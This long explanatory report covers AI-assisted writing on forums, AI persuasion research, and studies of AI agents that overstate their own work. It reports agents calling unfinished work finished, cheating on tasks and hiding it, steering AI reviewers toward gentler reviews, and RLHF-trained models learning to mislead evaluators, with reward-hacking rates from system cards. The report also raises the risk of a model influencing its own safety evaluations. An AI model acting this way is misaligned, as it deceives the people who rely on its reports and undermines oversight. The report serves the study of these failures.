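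Much of the debate about AI risk takes place on LessWrong, an internet forum with a rule against posts that an AI generated, co-wrote or heavily assisted. The site automatically rejects some submissions under this rule. The moderators explained that new users were flooding the site with largely AI-generated work, most of which fell below its standards. Their guidelines of March 2025 allowed some AI help if writers spent at least a minute on every 50 words and left out anything they had not verified or did not understand. A 3,000-word essay would take at least an hour, which is enough to read it several times but probably not to check a complicated argument.

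One rejected post shows what such a rule can filter out. Its author questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe, and disclosed that Claude had helped draft and structure the text. The main finding was that Gemini raised its estimate by 50 percentage points under sustained questioning. The main text gives Gemini's starting estimate as 30%, but the appendix gives it as 40%, rising to 80%, an increase of 40 points. It is unclear whether the author or Claude made this mistake, which anyone could find by comparing the two passages.

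A larger weakness in the post's reasoning was that a chatbot changing its mind under pressure provides little evidence about the future of AI. Agreement among three chatbots adds less than it seems to, because they learned from much of the same text. Treating them as three independent opinions is another case of correlation neglect. Neither problem appeared in the rejection notice, because the rule concerned how the author had produced the text.

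### A disputed comment and a disclosure

In April 2026, LessWrong users discussed whether AI should take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. One participant distinguished AIs that don't try hard enough from AIs that try but make innocent mistakes, and thought the mistakes might be more dangerous because they are harder to notice. A second participant agreed, restated the distinction, and added that they were not arguing for a handover, though nobody had suggested they were. A third suspected that a bot had written the second participant's comment.

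Someone then claimed to confirm the suspicion with an analysis that listed three supposed signs of machine writing: the unprompted denial, agreement that added nothing new, and a final sentence that sounded like the moral of a story. The analysis itself reads like a chatbot's answer, with its reassurance that the sceptic is right to be suspicious and its catchy label for each sign. The accused commenter replied that the odd sentence was only a clarification.

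None of this established who or what had written either text. The first sign only repeated the original suspicion, and people also agree at length and end with a moral. The claim that an AI wrote the analysis is also a guess based on its style. Even if the accusation was correct, it had no bearing on the question under discussion, which was whether innocent mistakes are the greater danger.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, volunteered the kind of information that those readers had tried to guess. His post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticises AI systems that overstate the quality of their own work. In a note after the introduction, he thanks 25 people for comments or discussion and says he wrote the post with significantly more help from Claude Opus 4.6 than usual, which he calls "somewhat ironic".

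Greenblatt's disclosure is useful, but it does not tell readers which sentences the AI wrote or how he checked them. His evidence is largely his own experience of working with these systems, which readers cannot look up. They can rely on his account as much as on his earlier writing if Claude only polished it, but they have no way to find out whether Claude added a plausible detail that he failed to notice. Greenblatt knows better than most people how such systems mislead their users and would presumably look out for it, but Hancock's expertise in misinformation did not stop him from missing errors made by an AI.

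The evidence from the safety debate is all anecdotal. A rejected post, a quarrel over one comment and a footnote show that the problem can arise, but not how often it does. No one is known to have measured how many arguments about AI risk contain errors made by an AI, or how many of those errors readers catch.

### Persuasive arguments and accurate ones

The evidence on how well AI persuades people is better. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Changed minds and donations show that arguments persuaded people, but they don't show that the arguments were correct.

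In earlier experiments on British political issues, with about 77,000 participants and 19 AI models, Hackenburg and a different group of co-authors measured accuracy as well as persuasiveness. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes in prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Much of the gain seemed to come from packing the conversation with factual claims. People who are convinced by the number of facts in an argument then have more to check, and a larger share of it is likely to be wrong.

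The link between persuasion and inaccuracy may not hold in other settings. The participants were discussing politics with a chatbot, not studying a technical argument about AI, and accurate evidence can also change people's minds. But the results suggest that feeling convinced by an AI-written argument is a poor substitute for checking it.

### Whether the source of an argument matters

Some people think that readers should judge an AI-written argument only on its content, since whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it. Readers who reject arguments by their origin will lose some good ones, including those of people who find writing difficult. They will also falsely accuse some people of using AI, since they often have only the style to go on. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down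 on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

Others reply that readers can't check every argument, so they have to decide which ones deserve their time, and knowing the source helps them decide. Polished prose used to be some evidence of care, because it took time to write.

AI help can make polished prose almost useless as evidence that a writer checked an argument carefully. Suppose that half of all writers check their arguments carefully, and that 80% of these careful writers produce polished text, compared with 20% of the careless ones. A polished text then has an 80% chance of coming from a careful writer. If everyone gets AI help and those shares rise to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to about 51%, even though writers are as careful as before.

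AI also shifts the work of checking arguments from writers to readers. A model can take seconds to produce an argument that an expert needs hours to verify. In a ruling that AFP reported, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that AI blunders in filings waste the time and money of both the court and the opposing party.

Which view is right depends on how much of the argument a reader can verify. If every step is on the page, as in a short proof, a reader with the time and skill to check it can ignore where it came from. Readers have to trust other claims, such as a report of what happened in an experiment or an assurance that someone read the sources, so it matters a great deal whether a person who knew the facts vouched for them. Courts call expert witnesses because judges can't assess the subject alone, which is why Provinzino could exclude Hancock's declaration without deciding whether his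 points were true.

She did not conclude that experts should stop using AI, and she reminded the attorney general's lawyers that each of them is personally required to check what they file. Under that rule, nobody has to guess who wrote a brief, because the lawyer who signs it is responsible for its errors whether they came from a colleague or a chatbot. The rule is harder to apply on a forum where many people write under pseudonyms and risk little by being wrong. A writer there could still earn some trust by listing which claims they checked and how, and readers would learn more from that list than from a statement that an AI helped.

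## AI agents that overstate their own work

AI agents often finish a task with a list of what they checked, and people use it to decide whether to look further. The list helps them only if it is accurate. In an April 2026 post on the Redwood Research blog, written with Claude's help, Ryan Greenblatt argued that these reports are often misleading. In his experience, agents report unfinished work as finished, play down problems and sometimes cheat without clearly saying so.

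### Unfinished work reported as finished

Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a paper on the *reversal curse*, a language model's tendency to miss that B is A after learning "A is B". He told the model to work on its own and be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project, or did less than he had asked, and left this out of its report. The skipped parts were typically the harder ones, which a program could not easily check.

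When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not. It is reassuring that the model did not lie, but its answer also suggests that it could have reported the gap without being asked.

In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once, so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones, so users still could not interrupt it. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Another agent ran a script to set up new computers and received error messages showing that the script had failed, but reported that the job was done.

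Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Many of the misleading reports he describes consist largely of true statements. For example, a report may list many completed steps but leave out the one that mattered. Someone who verified every item on the list would find nothing wrong. To find the omission, they would have to compare the work with the original instructions.

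Asking an AI directly whether its work has problems is a much easier check, and a more general request may not reveal them. Greenblatt had AIs build a set of puzzles that each took several steps to solve, and the first version gave away an intermediate answer in the question. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. However, asking this routinely can mislead an AI, which may take the question as a hint that something is wrong. On one occasion an AI kept asking Greenblatt where the issue was when there was none.

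### When another AI does the reviewing

An agent working for hours can produce more than its operator has time to read, so operators often ask a second AI to review the work. Greenblatt finds that this gives a reasonable picture in simple cases if he tells the reviewer to be critical and not to trust the first AI's descriptions. On harder tasks, the first AI's write-up sometimes persuades the reviewer that the work succeeded when it did not. This has occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for.

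Agents that start their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to a gentler review. When a reviewer finds a gap, the agent may call it a documented limitation or blame a time limit that does not exist, and reviewers often accept the excuse. Greenblatt tried to prevent this with software that let an agent stop only after it stated that it had gone through a checklist, but sometimes the agent's statement was false.

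An AI reviewer that reads an agent's account of its own work does not give an independent opinion. A reviewer that saw only the instructions and the finished work would not be misled by that account, but it would also miss any honest explanation of the agent's unusual choices.

Operators sometimes run several agents on the same task and keep the best result. If they choose the attempt with the best review, they may be selecting for cheating. Greenblatt found that a reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to actual progress, partly because attempts that cheat achieve less but look better. In one project, he asked a model to combine the approaches of several agents that were trying to raise a score. One of them had cheated openly. The model described how the approaches differed without clearly mentioning the cheating, and he wasted time refining a combination that included it. When he asked,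 the model said immediately that one agent had cheated.

Greenblatt estimates that instructions and reviews tailored to each problem let him solve about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another. These figures depend on his own judgement, and he expects general-purpose instructions and reviews to work less well.

### How far one person's experience goes

Greenblatt reports his informal observations and did not count tasks and failures. He worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and often let them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects fewer problems when a person works closely with an AI on ordinary programming. Some people have told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less. On some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, but he does not know how widely that applies.

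Other users have described similar behaviour. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote a paper with Claude's help and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. It had also left one source of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve. Schwartz knew the physics well enough to catch this, and concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

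One reader of the Redwood Research post asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. Greenblatt accepts that many of his examples could be either. The model's immediate admissions when questioned suggest that it could often recognise the gap between its report and its work, but the question may have prompted it to look again. The distinction makes no difference to someone who has already relied on a false report, but it matters for future models. Errors from lack of ability should become less common as models improve, while a more capable model that tries to look successful may do it more convincingly.

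Someone who works at an AI company did not dispute Greenblatt's specific claims but thought the post neglected the good news that current models do not appear to plot against their developers and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions. Another reader pointed out that employees in large organisations also exaggerate their success to get promoted, and that this may be easier to correct in an AI than in a company's staff. That would be a reason for optimism only if the developer can tell when the correction has worked.

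Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, and about a 45% chance that it will have virtually disappeared. These estimates are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Users might then see far fewer false reports on ordinary tasks, and so trust reports on difficult ones more than they should.

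### Why training may favour hidden errors

Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade difficult tasks during training. A developer has the model attempt many tasks, grades the results and adjusts the model so that it produces more of what scored well. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI. Training makes an error rarer if the grader catches it but more likely if the grader misses it, because the model then gets the same reward as for correct work. The errors that remain after training are therefore mostly ones that the grader misses, and users with the same blind spots will miss them too.

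An example shows when this makes things worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, with an obvious error in 10 answers and a hidden error in the other 10. The grader and the eventual user each catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of hidden ones. The grader then approves 89 answers, of which 80 are correct, 1 has an obvious error and 8 have hidden errors.

In the middle column of the table, training makes the model produce answers in the same proportions as those 89. In the last column, the model doesn't get more answers right, but it learns to make hidden errors instead of obvious ones.

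| | Before training | Fewer errors of the kind the grader catches | Hidden errors in place of obvious ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 55% | 28% | 20% |
| Undetected error rate | 9% | 7% | 16% |

In the middle column, users catch a much smaller share of the errors, but they are still better off because fewer errors remain. In the last column, training does harm because the model learns to disguise its failures. This is most likely when a task is too hard for the model to do properly, since it can then score higher only by making its failures more convincing. That would explain why Greenblatt sees the behaviour mostly on difficult tasks.

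Similar reasoning might explain why agents stop early. If training penalised long answers, or attempts failed when they ran out of space, a model could have learned to finish quickly and leave out the parts most likely to go wrong. Outsiders cannot see how Anthropic graded Claude, so these explanations are informed guesses. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if the grading were perfect.

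### Training models to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model trained to predict their ratings. The experiment used two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs.

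The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used ratings of answers and arguments like its own, and the other used general ratings of chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own, an average of 2.4 per program.

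They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
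|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific ratings | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, people approved more of its work, but its accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35% in the first setting, from 53% to 30% in the second, and from 70% to 52% for programs. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated these rates only on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setting, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

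Detection fell because the errors had become harder to see, not because the evaluators made less effort. They used the full three minutes for answers both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests afterward.

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58% but often failed the evaluator's first test.

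When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of predicted approval, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the problem arose because the grader missed some errors. They also tested a method that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on the models trained for predicted approval, so a tool that catches deliberate deception may not catch errors that training has hidden by accident.

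*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic, so the results are less secure than they look. In the question-answering setting, the program had shortened the passages so much that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to persuade.

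The critics reran only the question-answering experiment with general ratings. With a newer model and small fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared. After they also corrected the main bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate. Their work therefore neither confirms nor refutes the programming result. They also do not question the general claim that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

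The experiment therefore belongs in the last column of the earlier table, where the model cannot do the task and learns to disguise its failures. It is weak evidence that approval training usually has this effect when a model has the information it needs. The concern applies most when a model is graded on tasks it cannot do.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers measure false reports by giving models tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The right response is to report failure, so any claim of success is false. As with planted errors, the tester knows the correct answer in advance.

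Anthropic publishes the results for its models in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. It counts how often a model tries to cheat on impossible coding tasks, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that this model had the lowest rates up to then, at 37.5% and 20%. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came later, gave these rates:

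| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

With ordinary instructions, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as the two earlier Opus models. It cheated much less when the instructions ruled out cheating, so operators should explicitly forbid it. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so the test may have used as few as 40 attempts per model. If so, Opus 4.7 cheated in five attempts after being told not to, and its true rate could be from about 4% to 27%.

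OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as a model that checks its work and keeps going until it has finished. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The increase shows that a newer model can misreport its failures much more often than its predecessor. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because Apollo counted false claims about the result while Anthropic counted attempts to cheat.

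OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. This is a different fault from falsely claiming to have finished a task, so the comparison does not show whether the 29% rate has fallen. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the model also had "a lying problem".

These rates would be far too high as estimates for everyday work, since most tasks people give agents are possible. They also measure only how often a model makes a false claim or cheats, not how often its user notices.

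### How people check an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often users notice defects in a coding agent's work in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that failed the automatic checks in two, and had a hidden defect that passed them in the other two. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting the code, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

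Participants readily noticed the obvious defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They were still checking, since they did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks.

| What happened with the hidden defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required check | 6 |
| The participant checked only in general terms | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
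| A test revealed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Most failures came from checks that could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of the twelve people who faced this defect fixed it. In another task, the code wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended, and only one of twelve people fixed it.

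Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. A direct question had worked well for Greenblatt, but he was asking about steps the model had skipped. An agent can report an omission if it has a record of what it did. It may not have detected a mistake in its reasoning, and then a general request to look again may produce only reassurance.

Participants were highly confident in 34 of 43 tasks where they had missed a hidden defect and rated their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the code, so the difference does not prove that spending longer would have helped.

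Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. Similarly, the Greek teachers who were confident with technology were no better than their colleagues at challenging a wrong AI grade.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is still encouraging because an operator can use planted errors to give this kind of feedback.

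Seeing an obvious failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, people using an agent that is usually correct could quickly lose the caution they gain from an occasional visible failure.

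The 39% detection rate may not be typical of professional programming, because the tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users about their everyday habits. One described giving an agent a job, trying out a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Another said they didn't look at much of what an agent was doing unless something went wrong. Some described approving an agent's commands without examining them.

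Twelve interviews cannot show how common this is. A company could count how often its users approve an agent's requests, but its software would not record how many they had read. Approving a long request very quickly would be fairly good evidence that the user had not read it, but a slow approval would be only weak evidence that they had, since they might have been watching a video, as one interviewee did while an agent worked.

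### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proofs can also look right but be wrong. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new problems in their own field, which concerns choosing the best set of items when each extra item tends to add less value. They thought a strong student could solve each one within a day. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three, and in one case it disproved the researchers' conjecture and gave a valid alternative.

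Its proofs for the other two problems seemed plausible and even convincing at first, but they were wrong, and the researchers found the deep flaws only when they examined the proofs in detail. A largely correct proof also had smaller faults. It relied on a "standard mask bound", a term neither researcher had heard, although the result was sound. It also used an inequality without checking that the required condition held.

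Feldman and Karbasi were experts who had chosen the problems and expected mistakes, so they were about as well placed as anyone to find them. Checking the proofs still took so long that they limited the study to five problems and one model. A less specialised reader would probably have accepted the wrong proofs.

A program called Lean can remove this burden for some mathematics. A person or an AI writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the rules. It rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the accompanying explanation, so an AI can't get an unfinished proof accepted by reporting it as finished.

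Formal checking also makes much larger studies possible, because nobody could read hundreds of attempts as closely as Feldman and Karbasi read five. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested AI systems on 492 unproven conjectures about number sequences, stated in formal language. The systems resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 each. The study estimates that the best current models would resolve about 216 at $200 each.

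Verification also makes failure visible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures, giving each model one attempt per conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Astra's other 66 attempts reached their spending limit without a verified submission, so they counted as failures whatever the model might have written about its progress. A check like this would have prevented Greenblatt's agents from passing off a skipped step as finished.

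If developers use a proof checker as the grader in training, the model earns no reward for a proof with a hidden gap. But a formal statement can differ from what the mathematician meant. If it leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, Lean will confirm a proof of the wrong claim. This is a concern for *OEIS Open* because an earlier project translated its conjectures into formal language automatically. A person still has to compare each statement with the original, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

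Most tasks people give agents have no formal statement. Lean cannot determine whether an agent reproduced a paper faithfully, chose a fair comparison or mentioned the most important result, nor can it check much of alignment research. Operators can still use programs to check some things, such as whether every planned experiment ran and whether the figures in the report match the output files. Such checks would have revealed the skipped steps in Greenblatt's replication project, but not whether the remaining steps were done well.

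## Safety arguments that AI helps to write and check

Lean can check a proof, but an argument that a machine is safe also depends on test results and engineering judgement, so people have to decide whether it holds. For more than fifty years, engineers have written such arguments, called safety cases, for dangerous systems, and AI developers have started to do the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper by safety assurance researchers, reports that safety cases now feature in leading AI developers' safety policies. It applies methods from older engineering fields to AI systems that might only appear to share their developers' goals, or might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

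### Claims, evidence and reasoning

A safety case links claims to evidence through reasoning. For a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, part of an invented case might read:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump will not give a patient an overdose. |
| Evidence | In 500 tests, the pump stopped every time the flow rate rose above the set limit. |
| Reasoning | An overdose requires a flow rate above the limit, so a pump that always stops there cannot give one. |

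The claim could be false even if all 500 tests are genuine. If a nurse loads a stronger solution than usual, the patient can get an overdose at a normal flow rate. Safety engineers call an objection like this a *defeater*. Whoever writes the safety case would have to answer it, for instance by showing that the pump checks the concentration.

In a full safety case, each broad claim rests on narrower ones, and the narrowest rest on evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The developer reviews the case first, and then a certification authority decides whether to accept it. The authority's reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do. They may have to work so hard to find the argument in the documents that they mostly review its presentation.

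A language model can draft the claims and reasoning in a safety case, suggest defeaters or review the finished case. It can also help produce the evidence by writing the code that runs a test or analysing the results. Mistakes in the evidence may be the hardest for readers to find, because they can't tell from a test score alone whether it is correct.

### NASA's search for evidence of benefit

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for evidence that language models do this work well. The two NASA researchers found 14 papers, theses and other works on the subject. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal notation. Some proposed more than one use.

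Only eight of the works described a test of whether the models were effective. In four of these, researchers asked a model questions about safety-case diagrams, such as how many kinds of element they contain. The answers are in online manuals, and someone can know the notation well without being able to construct a sound argument.

Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully identified more than half of those that people had listed. But the examples came from papers older than the models, so the models might have seen the answers in training. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not demonstrated any benefit, and that there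 was no evidence of an ability that would extend to a full safety argument in any field.

Their other objections would apply even to a capable model. Most of the 14 works justified using AI by pointing out that people make mistakes. But people would still have to supervise the model, which is a different task from writing the argument, and nobody knows how well they do it. The hard part of a safety case is the thinking, and an engineer with a finished draft may be tempted to do less of it. The two researchers also wanted proponents to compare AI with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

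Their May 2025 slides include an example of an AI mistake that would be easy to catch. When asked about safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems, Google's AI overview correctly listed claims, evidence and arguments. It then gave advice on masks, gloves and full body suits, because it had confused "PES" with "PPE", the abbreviation for personal protective equipment.

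A lack of evidence of benefit isn't evidence of harm, and models have improved a great deal since this review. The review's claim that nobody can automate the thinking looks weaker now that AI systems have resolved open mathematical conjectures. But people still have to judge whether a safety case holds, so how well they supervise an AI's safety argument matters as much as it did in 2025, and the review found no experiments on it.

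### How an AI's list could narrow an engineer's search

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, tries to predict what happens when a safety engineer starts from an AI's list of hazards. The "shadow" is the set of hazards the engineer overlooks because the list drew attention elsewhere. For a robot that cares for elderly people, an AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but leave out how someone with dementia would react to a warning signal. An engineer who checks only the items on this list will make an omission error, the kind that training about automation bias did not reduce in the flight simulator.

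In Siddique's model, four effects each reduce the engineer's ability to find hazards that the AI missed:

| Effect | Share of ability that remains |
|---|---|
| The AI's list limits the kinds of hazard the engineer thinks of | 80% |
| Checking the list takes time away from looking for new hazards | 30% |
| The engineer drops some findings because the AI did not list them | 70% |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the AI works fast | 60% |

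The model multiplies these shares, which leaves the engineer with about 10% of their normal ability. Let *h* be the share of hazards the engineer would find alone, *a* the share the AI finds, and *s* the product of the four effects. If the engineer keeps everything the AI found, together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*)*sh*

Siddique assumes that the engineer alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI 65%. Together they then find only 68%. The AI misses 35% of the hazards, and the engineer catches fewer than one in eleven of those. That leaves 32% undetected, compared with 15% if the engineer had worked without the AI.

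With these values, the same formula shows that the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself for this way of working to match an engineer alone. The paper gives the threshold as 74%, which must be a mistake, because an AI that found 74% would bring the total to only 76%. An organisation that relied on the printed figure would switch to AI too soon.

The paper also compares other ways of dividing the work:

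| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| The AI makes a list and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The engineer does the analysis and the AI does the formatting and cross-referencing | 84% |
| The engineer makes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Working separately does better partly because it uses more people. With three reviewers instead of one, the AI-first method's total rises to 73%. Adding engineers could not raise the 88% for working separately, because the model assumes that they and the AI all overlook the same 12% of hazards. The assumed numbers are also slightly inconsistent. For one engineer and an AI working separately, the formula gives 84%, which is less than the engineer would find alone, even though combining the lists discards nothing.

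Siddique calls the values illustrative and did not test the model on engineers. In the most similar experiment the paper cites, AI help made management consultants do 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

The size of the predicted harm depends almost entirely on the assumed values. If each of the four effects left the engineer with 90% of their ability, the AI-first method would find 84.5% of hazards, about the same as an engineer alone. At 95% each, it would find 89%. Multiplying the effects may also count the same loss twice, since a short schedule may itself cause an engineer to neglect new hazards.

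The model's recommendation to let the engineer go first is better supported than its percentages. It is consistent with experiments in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. An outside assessor can't tell from a finished list whether an engineer searched for hazards or only edited the AI's suggestions, so Siddique advises assessors to ask how the people and the AI divided the work.

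### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

A developer could also write the safety case without AI and ask a language model to criticise it. Yu and colleagues tested four models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on four published cases, including one for a painkiller pump. The models judged each case on four criteria, including whether its structure was correct and whether its argument was convincing. The researchers used three kinds of instructions and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

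Two of the cases had known defects. Different items shared the same label, and some claims had no support. The models usually found at least half of the duplicate labels but did not reliably find all of them, and they missed some of the unsupported claims. All four also made things up. Gemini reported that the claim about the pump giving too little medicine had no evidence, although the case provided some. That claim shared a label with one that was unsupported, which seems to have caused the error.

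One of the researchers rated each review's usefulness from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful). With step-by-step instructions, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 1.5 and 2 for reviews of structure, but between 2.7 and 3 for reviews of whether the argument was convincing. The other three models were also less useful for the second kind of review. A developer who used these models would get the most help with structural defects, which are the easiest to find without them.

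The models hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was between −0.16 and 0.15. Taking a vote among several models would therefore have done little to settle how good the cases were.

The researchers had no complete list of the flaws in the four cases, so they could not calculate a detection rate. Someone could calculate one by planting faulty inferences in sound safety cases, but experts may find it hard to agree on what counts as a serious flaw.

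Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two experts had rated AI-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. The experts scored how well each defeater described the flaw, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a similar scale. When scoring the reasons why the cruise-control flaws mattered, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as expected by chance, though both gave most of those reasons the top score.

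Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters the two experts had agreed on, so that it could rate new ones more consistently. It did fairly well, averaging 0.84 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. But because the program learned its standard from those two experts, if both tend to approve a plausible but irrelevant objection, the program will consistently rate it favorably too.

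### Claude Opus 4.6 and the tests of its own abilities

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the model helped to produce evidence about its own safety. Before the release in February, staff used the model extensively, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. The card attributes this to time pressure and says that Anthropic's evaluations increasingly rely on its own models.

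Evaluation software gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the result. A well-meant repair to this software can change the score. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability keeps crashing because some attempts run out of memory, and an AI model fixes this by recording those attempts as failures. The test then runs, but its score makes the tested model look less capable than it is. Someone who reads the score in a safety case would have no reason to suspect the error.

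The risk Anthropic named was that a model with harmful goals could deliberately influence the software meant to measure it. The company did not think this risk was significant with Opus 4.6, because it believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because much of the evidence about the model's goals came from evaluations, and the question was whether the model could have affected those evaluations. It still provides some support, because some of the evidence came from outside testers and from staff who had used the model in their work. The first reason does not depend on the tests of Opus 4.6, but it is a general belief about training that a safety case would have to support with separate evidence.

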